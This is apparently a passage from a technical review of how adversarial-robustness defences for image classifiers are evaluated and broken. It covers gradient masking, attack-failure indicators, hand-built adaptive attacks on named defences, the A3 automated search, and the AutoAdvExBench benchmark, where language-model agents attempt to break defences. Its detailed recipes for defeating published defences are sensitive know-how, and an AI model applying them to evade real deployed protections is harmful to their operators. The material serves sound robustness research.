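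- **More steps or restarts lower the accuracy.** The attack had not finished, so the earlier figure was too high. They advise doubling the number of steps to see whether the result changes, and trying at least ten random starting points. On CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, 100 to 1,000 steps are generally enough, but some defences have needed a million.
- **The attack fails even with the randomness fixed.** An evaluator can make a random defence use the same random choice every time. If the attack still fails, randomness is not what stopped it, and the attack probably has another fault.

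Comparing attacks image by image is most informative, because two attacks may leave the same average accuracy even when one breaks many images that the other does not.

The unlimited attack can reveal gradient masking even in networks that have no defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary networks to tell whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. Three of the networks kept some accuracy against attacks that could change the image without limit, because rounding errors had turned their gradients into zeros. The researchers fixed the attacks with a two-class version of the DLR loss, since the original needs at least three classes.

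Reading a model's design is not enough to rule out gradient masking. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in fully differentiable models that contain nothing like JPEG compression. According to *Auto-ART*, Li and colleagues found that TRADES, a common form of adversarial training, can also mask gradients, depending on the batch size and learning rate.

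A defence can also mask its gradients without showing the symptoms. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn readers not to follow it blindly. Many researchers nevertheless used the original five signs as a test that could rule out gradient masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) shows that Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside the network, masks gradients without showing any of the five signs. On photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, an adversarially trained network had 50.94% accuracy under PGD, and adding the noise raised this to 60.60%. When the attack averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50%, so the noise had made the network less robust.

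Part of the explanation may be that randomness also weakens black-box attacks. Carlini and colleagues say that the models that most commonly defeat gradient-free attacks are randomised ones. So when a white-box attack beats a black-box one on a random defence, that is only weak evidence that the gradient is sound. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checks, but accept that this may still miss some cases.

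### Automatic indicators

A program can run many of these checks. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines six indicators, each linked to a fix.

| Indicator | When it is positive | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it gives an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | At 100 random points very close to the image, the loss differs from its original value by at least 10% on average | EOT |
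| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example on the way but returns a later point that is not adversarial | Return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps | More steps or a different step size |
| Transfer failure | The result fools the substitute model used for the attack but not the defended model | A loss or substitute that includes the whole defence |
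| Unconstrained attack failure | An attack with no limit on the changes fails | A different loss |

Evaluators check the first two on ten images before running the full attack, which would be pointless with a broken gradient. They use the others afterwards to decide what to change before trying again.

Pintor and colleagues applied the method to seven defences, with 100 test images each. The original evaluations had given robust accuracies from 32% to 95%, and the repaired attacks reduced all of them to 9% or less. For one defence, an ensemble of networks trained to disagree, the original evaluation had run PGD for only ten steps. With 100 steps, accuracy fell from 48% to zero. Deep Neural Rejection, which no one had broken before, fell from 75% to 3%. None of the indicators was positive for two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network and the other of an adversarially trained network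 that kept 48% robust accuracy.

The versions of PGD in all four of the most-used attack libraries had the silent success bug, which meant they returned the last point even if an earlier one had fooled the model. Cinà and colleagues later found five programming errors in the attacks they compared. Such errors make a defence look stronger than it is, even if it doesn't mask gradients.

The results for six further models, most of them from RobustBench, are harder to interpret. The unconstrained attack failed on at least two of ten images for every model. Pintor and colleagues concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable, but they did not find a lower robust accuracy for any of the models. If an attack gets stuck far from the original image, that is a reason to try another loss, but it does not show that the attack missed an adversarial example within the much smaller budget.

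Diagnosing a failed attack is easier to automate than repairing it. A program can return the best point or add more steps, but Pintor and colleagues say the last two repairs in the table are hard to automate because they require a loss suited to the defence. They also say that an evaluation with no positive indicators may still be wrong, just as software that passes its tests may still have bugs.

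Later tools have tried to screen with less effort or in more detail. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes metrics for how strongly a network masks its gradients, in place of a yes-or-no answer. *Auto-ART* reports that masking was present in 92% of the configurations its screening step flagged. This figure reflects how often the check raises false alarms but not how many masked models it misses, which matters more to someone relying on a clean result.

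### Planting adversarial examples

The indicators test for known faults. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel, Tramèr and Carlini instead change the defended model for each test image so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds it.

1. Keep all of the defended network except its last layer.
2. Pick random points within the allowed distance of the image, usually 999 in the interior and one at a corner of the allowed region.
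3. Train a new last layer to put the image and the interior points in one class and the corner point in another. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack, starting from the image. The corner point is a planted adversarial example, so a good attack should be able to find a change of class.
5. Try about as many random points as the attack used, to see how easy the problem was.

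The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95. The evaluator can make the test harder by moving the boundary between the classes closer to the planted point, which leaves a smaller target. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. If it never does, the attack fails the test. If it does, but random guessing does nearly as well on that version, the test was too easy for the result to count as a pass.

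If a defence detects and rejects adversarial examples, a sound attack on it has to pass two tests. In the first, the attack must find a planted example that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might pass this test by luck, so the second test uses a planted example that the detector rejects.

Zimmermann and colleagues ran the test on 13 published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. All 13 original evaluations had overstated robustness, and 11 of them failed the test. Two of these 11 defences had not been broken before:

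- A defence by Sarkar and colleagues scored 0.04. Some of its layers kept updating their statistics during the attack, so the model changed while the attack was running. After Zimmermann and colleagues froze those layers and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the score was 1.0 and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.
- A detector by Yang and colleagues scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two tests, because the original attack ignored the detector. A new attack on both parts scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

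Two flawed evaluations still passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move the model away from its own prediction rather than from the correct label, so when the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test could not expose this mistake because the modified model always starts with the right answer. In the other, random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of the images, and the researchers could not make the test harder.

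An evaluation that fails the test is poor evidence of robustness, but the defence might still be robust. A pass is also limited evidence, because finding a planted example in a two-class problem may be easier than finding a natural one in the original model. Four of the attacks that had broken these defences failed the test, which suggests that stronger attacks may exist. The standard version of the test also assumes a simple last layer, so a defence with an unusual design needs its own version, written by someone who understands the design.

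### A recent case

*Ensemble everything everywhere*, a defence from 2024, runs a network on noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of the network's layers. It had 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Its gradients also seemed useful, because an unlimited attack that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" produced recognisable cat features.

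Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found strong signs of masking. A plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes, and the original attack found the planted adversarial example only 60% of the time. They then improved the attack one step at a time, measuring accuracy on 100 images:

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
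|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, run on a copy that takes a plain average of the layers' predictions | 32.6% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% |
| The same, with further tuning and another loss | 11.3% |

The sensible-looking gradients had been misleading. Many robust models have them, but so do some models with little robustness.

The first version of this attack ran in several stages and reset the budget at each one, so the final changes were up to ten times larger than the threat model allowed. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's creators, found the bug. The corrected version saves its images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the originals and runs the unmodified defence on them. This guards against the opposite error of declaring a defence broken because of an invalid attack.

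## Adapting the attack to the defence by hand

An attack can have a good gradient and still fail because it optimises the wrong objective. For example, if a defence combines a classifier with a detector, an attack that only fools the classifier will produce images that the detector rejects. Much of the work in an adaptive attack is choosing an objective that suits the defence. The fullest account of how experts do this is the 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues, who broke thirteen defences and recorded how they did it.

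Earlier papers of this kind usually presented only the attack that finally worked. Tramèr and colleagues suspected this was partly why evaluations were still weak. People reused attacks that had broken older defences without considering how to adapt them to new defences. The 2020 study therefore includes first impressions, guesses and failed attempts.

All thirteen defences came from papers accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences. The researchers picked one defence for each basic idea and reported on every defence they picked, so they did not leave out any that withstood their attacks. They say nearly all the original evaluations included adaptive attacks, but they also report that three of the papers contained no analysis of them. The creators of twelve of the defences confirmed the new results.

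### From reading the paper to a working attack

The method was much the same each time:

1. Read the paper, looking for reasons why the defence might still be vulnerable and for odd results in its evaluation.
2. Read the code, which may differ from the description in the paper.
3. Form hypotheses about why earlier attacks failed and what a successful one would have to do.
4. Build the simplest loss function on which gradient descent might work, and choose a method of optimising it.
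5. Run the attack, work out why it fell short, and go back to step 3.

Odd results often gave the first clue. In the original evaluation of *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, a detector of adversarial examples, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and over 32% of the time with another common loss. These two losses normally give results within a few points of each other. They differed here because the PGD code did not take the sign of the gradient, so the size of each step depended on the size of the gradient. For cross-entropy, that can be anywhere from about 1 down to 0.00001 or less, so the attack hardly moved when the classifier was confident.

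*Ensemble Diversity*, which trains networks to disagree, reported higher robustness than a leading adversarially trained model, but its original evaluation ran PGD for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues thought the result unlikely. They reduced accuracy from 48% to 7% by using more and larger steps, with three repeats from different starting points. They then switched to an attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves back towards the original, which reduced accuracy to zero after a few repeats.

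They drew seven themes from the thirteen cases:

- **Keep the attack simple.** It is easier to find out why a simple attack has failed. Their attacks were always simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers.
- **Attack the whole defence, or something close to it.** *Mixup Inference* blends each image with several others before classifying it. Its creators reported about 57% accuracy under an adaptive attack. Plain PGD, run through the blending step as well as the classifier, left 43.9%, almost the same as the 42.5% that the classifier had without the defence.
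- **Find the parts that matter and target those.** A complicated defence may depend on only one or two of its components.
- **Change the objective if that makes the attack easier.** The attacker can aim for each wrong class in turn, or try to make the network represent the image as it would represent an image from another class.
- **Use a consistent loss.** A higher loss should always mean a better attack.
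- **Try different ways of optimising the loss.** A black-box method sometimes works better than a gradient, even when the attacker has the gradient.
- **Use a strong attack in adversarial training.** If the attack used for training misses adversarial examples, the network does not learn to resist them.

### A loss that rises only when the attack improves

Inconsistent losses are a different problem from gradient masking. The attack may compute the gradient correctly but optimise the wrong quantity, so more steps and restarts do not help.

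*Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* provides a clear example. It trains one detector for each class i, which gives the image a score hᵢ(x). In one version of the defence, the class with the highest score is the answer, and the defence rejects the image if that score is below a threshold. Its creators attacked it by maximising the highest score among the wrong classes:

L(x′, y) = max_{i≠y} hᵢ(x′)

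The attack can raise this loss without changing the answer. Suppose there are three classes, class 1 is correct, and the threshold is 3.

| Image | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Original loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Correct |
| Candidate A | 9 | 6 | 5 | 6 | Correct |
| Candidate B | 3 | 3.5 | 1 | 3.5 | Wrong and accepted |

The original loss is higher for candidate A, even though only candidate B fools the defence. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a target class t and maximised

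L_t(x′) = h_t(x′) − max_{i≠t} hᵢ(x′)

With class 2 as the target, this is −3 for candidate A and 0.5 for candidate B, so the better attack now has the higher loss. Once the target class was ahead by a small margin, the attack switched to raising h_t itself, to get it over the threshold. Running this attack on CIFAR-10 with each of the nine wrong classes as the target reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%. In another version of the defence, an ordinary classifier predicts the class and the detector for that class checks the prediction. A similar change of loss reduced this version's robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. Both results were measured with the defence allowed to reject 5% of clean images by mistake.

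Tramèr and colleagues had expected the defence to survive, and they write that its creators "seemed to have done everything right" in the original evaluation.

### k-Winners-Take-All

Neural networks apply an activation function to each layer's output. The usual one, ReLU, sets negative values to zero. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced it with a function that keeps the k largest values in the layer and sets the rest to zero. In their main tests, k was a tenth or a fifth of the layer's size. They wanted adversarial examples to be "evasive rather than eliminated", so the defence deliberately makes the gradient useless.

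Suppose k is 2 and a layer produces the values 3.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 0.50. The function passes on 3.00 and 2.01. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 2.02, it replaces 2.01. If the next layer gives the second value a weight of 1 and the third a weight of −1, their combined contribution jumps from 2.01 to −2.02. The gradient just before the jump does not reflect it. Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer with random weights, even small changes to the input will usually alter which values are passed on.

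They also considered BPDA, but they knew of no suitable smooth stand-in for their function and argued that the errors of any stand-in would build up from layer to layer. They therefore predicted that any attack that estimates gradients would fail.

On CIFAR-10, their strongest attack reduced accuracy to 13.1% on a normally trained network and 50.7% on an adversarially trained one. Tramèr and colleagues quote the second figure as 50.0%. The paper's black-box attacks used adversarial examples made on a different network, which works well only if the two networks are very similar. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best such attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

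Tramèr and colleagues began with ordinary PGD, using 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They plotted the gap between the correct logit and the largest incorrect one as they moved away from an image in a random direction. The gap stayed roughly level, jumped, and stayed level again, all within a 0.1% change to the input. Each gradient was therefore accurate only over a tiny distance, much shorter than a typical PGD step.

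This suggested measuring the slope over a wider area. On a staircase, each step is flat, but comparing heights several steps apart shows which way is up. The attack does this by adding random noise to the image and comparing the resulting losses. The standard form of this estimate is

g(x) = (1/σM) Σᵢ uᵢ [L(x + σuᵢ, y) − L(x − σuᵢ, y)]

where the uᵢ are M/2 random directions. If moving in a direction raises the loss, that direction gets a positive weight in the sum, and if moving in it lowers the loss, it gets a negative weight. Tramèr and colleagues used M = 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each step, with the noise level σ equal to the budget of 8/255. The formula printed in their paper averages the gradients at the noisy points instead. But this would leave out the jumps, and their text describes estimating the slope from differences in the loss. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in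 *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, identify the attack as NES, a black-box method that uses the estimate above.

After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the normally trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The attack ran the network about two million times per image, compared with at most 5,000 times for Square Attack in the standard suite. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, an adversarially trained network with ordinary ReLU kept 43.6% accuracy, so the new activation function had probably made adversarial training much less effective. The likely reason is that the attack used in training could not find this network's adversarial examples.

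### The Odds are Odd

*The Odds are Odd* is a detector that relies on a difference between the adversarial examples made by standard attacks and ordinary images. Random noise barely affects the logits of a typical clean image, but it often changes those of an adversarial example. If y is the class that the model predicts and i is any other class, the detector computes

Dᵢ(x) = E[(z(x + δ)ᵢ − z(x + δ)_y) − (z(x)ᵢ − z(x)_y)]

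where z gives the logits and the average is over random noise δ. The detector rejects the image if Dᵢ exceeds a threshold for any class i.

The original evaluation used several attacks, including PGD with EOT, which averages over the noise. It gave no obvious sign of a mistake. Tramèr and colleagues found the weakness by splitting the statistic into two terms:

Dᵢ(x) = s₁ + s₂, where s₁ = E[z(x + δ)ᵢ − z(x + δ)_y] and s₂ = z(x)_y − z(x)ᵢ

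The term s₁ is large if noise often makes the model switch to class i. The term s₂ is large if the model is very confident in its answer before any noise is added. The attack must keep the sum small to get past the detector. The following invented numbers, with a threshold of 3, show why the earlier attacks could not.

| Image | s₁ | s₂ | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | −7 | 8 | 1 | Accepted |
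| From PGD | −15 | 30 | 15 | Rejected |
| From an attack that makes the smallest possible change | 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 | Rejected |
| From PGD with EOT | −22 | 30 | 8 | Rejected |
| From an attack that imitates a clean image | −6 | 8 | 2 | Accepted |

PGD makes the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer, so s₂ is abnormally large. An attack that makes the smallest possible change stops just past the boundary between two classes, where noise easily reverses the answer, so s₁ is large. Adding EOT to PGD reduces s₁ but not s₂.

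A successful attack therefore needs the model to be about as confident, and about as stable under noise, as it is on a clean image. The researchers achieved this by copying the logits of a real image x_t from another class, minimising

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

This attack fooled the classifier every time. The detector caught only 17% of these images, compared with a claimed detection rate of 71.4% for attacks on CIFAR-10. A more computationally intensive version of the detector, which used ten kinds of noise and thousands of noisy copies of each image, caught 10%. Tramèr and colleagues then applied EOT to the logit-matching loss, so that the logits would also match under noise. The detection rate fell to 0%, below the detector's false-alarm rate on clean images.

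The original evaluation also used EOT, but with an objective that made the model too confident. Hosseini and colleagues had independently published a very similar logit-matching attack in 2019. This attack might not work against every version of the detector, because the logits of an image from another class are hard to match in adversarially trained networks.

### Choosing the target, the loss and the amount of detail

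The themes suggest what to try, but the attacker still has to decide which ones apply. Two of them, "attack the whole defence" and "target the parts that matter", can even conflict.

One defence classifies images with a generative model. For each class, it runs three networks on random samples and combines four terms into a score. A detector rejects unusual outputs. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that some terms mattered more than others, so they compared them between classes and found that only one varied much. Running PGD on that term alone reduced accuracy to below 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attack ignored the detector, which still caught only 20% of the attacked images on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10.

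They then tried to fool the detector by minimising the quantity it measured, which was slow and did not work. They later noticed an easier target, which they admit they had overlooked at first. On CIFAR-10, the defence first passes each image through a standard pretrained network, and the rest of the defence depends on that network's output. Making this output match that of an image from another class fooled both the classifier and the detector every time.

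Sometimes the best way to adapt an attack is to remove a component of the defence. In a defence based on error-correcting codes, each of several networks produces one digit of a code for the image's class. The step that combined their outputs applied exponentials and logarithms that should mostly have cancelled out, but rounding errors corrupted the gradient. The defence's creators had measured nearly 40% accuracy under an L∞ budget of 0.5, and they took the steep fall in accuracy as the budget grew as evidence against gradient masking. To Tramèr and colleagues, the same result suggested masking, because a budget of 0.5 is large enough to turn any image solid grey and accuracy should have reached zero. They removed the unnecessary operations and changed the loss, and at the normal budget accuracy fell from a reported 57% to less than 20%. Targeting each wrong class from five starting points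 brought it below 5%.

Changing the loss may require understanding how the defence classifies images. *Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy* trains a network to place each image near a fixed point for its class, and the predicted class is the one whose point is nearest. The largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the logits by a constant, a fix that had worked on an older defence, reduced accuracy only from 24% to 18%. The attackers then directly minimised the distance to each wrong class's point, and accuracy fell below 0.5%.

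The detector in *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* accepts an image only if noise does not change the model's output much and PGD needs only a few steps to change the answer. Its creators had tried to satisfy both conditions with a four-term loss. Tramèr and colleagues needed no loss for the detector. They made an ordinary high-confidence adversarial example and searched along the straight line between it and the original image for a point that passed both checks. Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10, and the detector caught none of the images.

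They also knowingly broke their own rule about consistent losses. *EMPIR* takes a majority vote among three networks that store numbers with different precision. An attack needs to fool only two of them, so a loss that averages all three can waste effort on the third. They tried the average first because it was simple. It cut accuracy to 1.5% after 100 steps with a perturbation budget of 0.031, while the original evaluation had reported 13.5% with a budget about three times as large. This was enough to show that the claim was wrong, so they did not need a better loss. They conclude that the themes are not "hard-and-fast rules".

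### A re-evaluation in 2024

Researchers still follow much the same method. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) reported in *Ensemble everything everywhere* that their defence, without adversarial training, reached accuracies under AutoAttack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, re-evaluated a version they trained with the published code. Its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 was lower, at the 61.8% given earlier.

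The most important decision in their attack was to target a component called CrossMax. The defence gets a separate set of logits from each of several layers in the network, and CrossMax combines them in three steps:

1. From each layer's logits, subtract that layer's largest logit.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer gave the class.
3. For each class, output the third-highest score among the layers.

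Fort and Lakshminarayanan based this rule on Vickrey auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. The rule stops one badly fooled layer from determining the answer. As the attacker raises a class's score in one layer, a different layer may move into third place, so the attacker has to keep changing which layer to attack. They intended this, but it probably also makes the gradient less useful, because the gradient depends on whichever layers count at that moment.

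Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average and found that attacking this simplified copy worked much better. Either CrossMax provided most of the defence's robustness, or it was hiding the gradient. To find out which, they made adversarial examples on the simplified copy and tried them on the real defence. Many still worked, so CrossMax had been hiding the gradient.

On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack left 47.9% accuracy and PGD with 500 steps left 34.6%. Using the simplified copy reduced accuracy to 22.2%, adding EOT reduced it to 19.5%, and further tuning reduced it to 13.8%. Schlarmann, Croce and Hein had independently found the same substitution. Their attack used Auto-PGD, starting with three times the permitted budget and gradually reducing it to the correct size. It left 13.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100. Counting an image as broken if either team's attack succeeded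 left 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. All figures are from 100 test images, with a standard deviation of about two points between runs.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) shows how quickly the budget error in the first version of this attack built up. The total change was about 30.5/255 after four rounds and could reach 160/255 after the default 20.

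Fort also tested a stronger version of the defence, using 54 layers, and measured over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under a correctly limited attack. He calls this figure preliminary, and like any accuracy under attack it is only an upper bound. Fort also questioned whether every successful attack should count. At a lecture, two images altered within the budget fooled both the model and the audience, who called a house a road and the sea a mountain. This is weak evidence, because there were only two images and the audience chose from a short list of classes. But if a change does alter what people see, the model's new answer may not be a mistake, and whether it is one cannot be determined from the attack code.

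### Whether adaptive attacks can be automated

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that no tool, "no matter how sophisticated", will be able to evaluate a defence comprehensively.

The cases are good evidence that no single fixed attack is enough. Yao and colleagues count nine loss functions in the thirteen evaluations. Five of the defences detect adversarial examples, and a standard suite doesn't directly apply to these because it has no loss for the detector. The cases don't rule out a procedure that chooses the right attack for each defence, because a procedure can start from the details of the defence and then select or write a loss for it, as the researchers did.

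Tramèr and colleagues also offer an informal "no-free-lunch theorem", which states that for any attack, one can build a weak defence that stops it. This is a good reason not to rely on a fixed suite, but it is less clear how the theorem applies to a program that designs a new attack for each defence. One could treat the whole program as the attack and try to build a weak defence that defeats it, but one could equally try this against a particular human expert. The argument suggests that no evaluator will find every weakness, but does not show that people can find weaknesses that programs cannot.

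A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues raised a related doubt. The reviewer agreed with the claim in general but noticed that many of the defences had fallen to PGD with better settings that an automatic tool should also be able to find, and asked "how many of the thirteen papers really require a careful adaptive attack?" The descriptions of the cases suggest that about half do.

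| What the successful attack needed | Defences |
|---|---|
| A known attack with suitable settings, applied to the whole defence | k-Winners-Take-All, Robust Sparse Fourier Transform, Ensemble Diversity, EMPIR, Mixup Inference, ME-Net |
| The loss its creators had already described, with new code | Temporal Dependency, a detector for speech recognition |
| A loss, target or modified copy chosen for that defence | The Odds are Odd, the generative classifier, Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy, error-correcting codes, Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, Turning a Weakness into a Strength |

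The division is rough because finding suitable settings can also take judgement. The attack on k-Winners-Take-All was a known method, but the researchers chose it only after plotting the loss and seeing why PGD had failed.

AutoAttack's results on some of the same defences are also mixed. ME-Net, which appears twice below, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. The figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10. The AutoAttack results come from Croce and Hein, and the two teams may not have tested identical copies of each model.

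| Defence | AutoAttack | Attack made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained | 18.5% | 0.16% |
| Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy | 0.0% | Under 0.5% |
| ME-Net | 18.2% | 15% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 26.3% | 32% |

The hand-made attack was much stronger than the fixed suite only against k-Winners-Take-All. Against Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy, the fixed suite did at least as well as an attack designed around the defence's decision rule, and against the adversarially trained ME-Net it seems to have done better. Even on k-Winners-Take-All, a search program by Yao and colleagues reached 2.31% without using NES.

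A second reviewer asked whether the failures in the paper could be turned into a set of automatic strategies. After reading the researchers' reply, the reviewer accepted that adaptive attacks beat AutoAttack in many cases. That answers the question only for AutoAttack and leaves open whether another program could work through the method itself.

The cases suggest that such a program is possible. The researchers worked mainly from the paper, the code and the model's outputs, which a program can also use. They could check each guess by running the defended model. They needed no new attack techniques, and separate teams found nearly the same attacks on *The Odds are Odd* and on *Ensemble everything everywhere*. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues described the work as mainly "an exercise in rigorously applying known techniques" until the defence breaks or the attacker runs out of things to try.

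The difficult part is making good guesses. The researchers had to notice that a result was suspiciously good, work out which component was responsible, and decide when a crude loss was good enough. AutoAdvExBench, which Carlini and Tramèr helped to create, tests whether a program can do this, which the 2020 study did not. Carlini and colleagues report that one AI agent broke 75% of the defences rewritten as simple exercises but only 13% of those in their original research code.

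## Letting programs and AI agents adapt the attack

In 2021, a year after Tramèr and colleagues ruled out automating adaptive attacks, Yao and colleagues released Adaptive AutoAttack (A3), a program that partly automates them. They had noticed that experts build their attacks largely from the same components. Given a new defence, A3 tries combinations of these components and keeps the ones that work best.

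### Searching through combinations of known parts

A3 has three things to choose for each defence:

- An attack method and its settings. It has eight methods, including PGD, Auto-PGD, FAB, Square Attack and NES, and can add random restarts or EOT to any of them.
- A simplified copy of the network. A3 can delete any operation whose output is the same size as its input, or use BPDA on it. For BPDA it has three stand-ins: one that changes nothing, and two small networks that it trains to imitate the operation.
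- A loss function. There are five formulas, including cross-entropy, the DLR and the logit-matching loss that defeated *The Odds are Odd*. Each can use logits or probabilities, and can aim for a particular class, for any wrong class, or for both at once.

A3 creates its images on the simplified copy but tests them on the real defence. A poor copy can therefore waste time but cannot produce a false success.

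There are far too many combinations to try them all on every image, so the search works in stages:

1. Run Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on each possible simplified copy, and keep the copy on which it works best.
2. Pick 100 test images and try 64 attacks on them. A statistical model of the results so far suggests the settings for each new attempt.
3. Keep the best 16 attacks and test them on 200 images. Keep the best 4 of those and test them on 400 images, then keep the winner.
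4. Set aside the images that the winner breaks, and repeat steps 2 and 3 on the rest until there are three attacks to run in sequence.

Step 3 is a version of *successive halving*, which uses little computation on poor candidates and more on promising ones. Finding one attack takes 64 × 100 + 16 × 200 + 4 × 400 = 11,200 attempts on single images. Running all 64 candidates on the 10,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set would take 640,000 attempts.

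### Results on 24 defences

Yao and colleagues compared A3 with AutoAttack on 24 defended models, after adding BPDA to AutoAttack so that it could attack defences with missing derivatives. On 10 models, A3 found adversarial examples for an extra 3.0% to 50.8% of the test images. On the other 14, the two results differed by no more than 0.7 points, and A3's attacks typically ran about twice as fast. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies for some of these models.

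| Defence | AutoAttack | A3 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained model from RobustBench | 62.80% | 62.79% |
| Image transformations | 22.30% | 12.14% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained, ε = 4/255 | 64.91% | 63.56% |
| The same, with 30 seconds per image for each attack | 64.91% | 17.70% |
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 77.64% | 39.54% |
| The same, with eight attacks in sequence instead of three | 77.64% | 26.87% |

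The search added almost nothing against models with ordinary adversarial training, which fits the earlier evidence that AutoAttack suits these models. It helped most against detectors, randomised defences and defences that mask their gradients.

The results for k-Winners-Take-All depended on the time limit for each attack. With at most three seconds per image, the defence looked about as robust as it had under AutoAttack, but with 30 seconds its accuracy fell below 18%. The longer search took about 26 hours, and running the attack it found took another 38 hours. A search that stops too early can therefore overstate robustness, just as a fixed suite can.

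A3 sometimes did better than an expert. Stutz and colleagues attacked their own detector with a purpose-built method that reduced its accuracy to 36.9%, or 31.6% after they added black-box attacks. A3 reduced it to 26.87%, even though its parts did not include that method. It chose a loss that measures the gap between the two highest probabilities, which is close to what the purpose-built attack optimised.

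In another case, A3 found a different attack from the human one. Tramèr and colleagues had broken *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* by searching along a line between two images, which reduced accuracy to 0%. A3 reduced it to 3.07% by running PGD with a weak loss. The weak loss helped because the detector looks for overconfident predictions, which this attack did not produce. Yao and colleagues had kept weak and outdated methods in A3's search for cases like this one.

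Searching is also useful because the BPDA stand-in that works better against one defence can work worse against another. Against thermometer encoding, the stand-in that changes nothing left 18.5% accuracy and the larger of the two small networks left 3.7%. Against a defence that uses JPEG compression, the stand-in that changes nothing left 9.6% and the larger network left 14.9%.

A3 can only combine the parts in its library. Yao and colleagues called inventing truly new attacks "a highly creative process" and left it to people, who would add each new technique to the library. People also have to notice when all the available losses have the same fault. The dummy-class defences in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* exploit one such fault in the basic objective that most automated tools share.

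### Agents that start from research code

A3 needs a defence that already runs, in a form that a program can take apart, but an evaluator often starts with a paper and some badly documented code. AutoAdvExBench tests whether an AI agent, a language model that can run code and use other tools, can build a working attack from these.

To build the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues started with 612,495 research papers and narrowed them down to 211 that proposed clearly different defences and had public code. Most of the code still did not run after a few hours of work, which left 46 papers, from which they took 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from an online course, whose teachers had rewritten published defences to be as easy to analyse as possible.

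The agent gets the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on them is less than half its clean accuracy. This is a rough criterion. A defence with 90% clean accuracy counts as broken at 44%, although experts often get close to zero. It would also count as broken if it correctly claimed 40% robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the accuracy for every defence instead. They also warn that some of the benchmark's copies of defences are simplified, so breaking one doesn't settle whether the original is broken.

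Existing general-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues therefore wrote an agent that follows the steps a person would take:

1. Turn the code into a function that takes an image and returns a probability for each class.
2. Make this function differentiable.
3. Run the one-step attack from the panda example, to check that the gradient points in a useful direction.
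4. Extend it to a full attack with many steps.

They ran this agent with several language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The table shows how many of the 51 real defences each version got through at each step.

| Model | Working function | Differentiable | One-step attack | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| o1 | 18 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| o3-mini | 14 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
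| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 22 | 13 | 11 |

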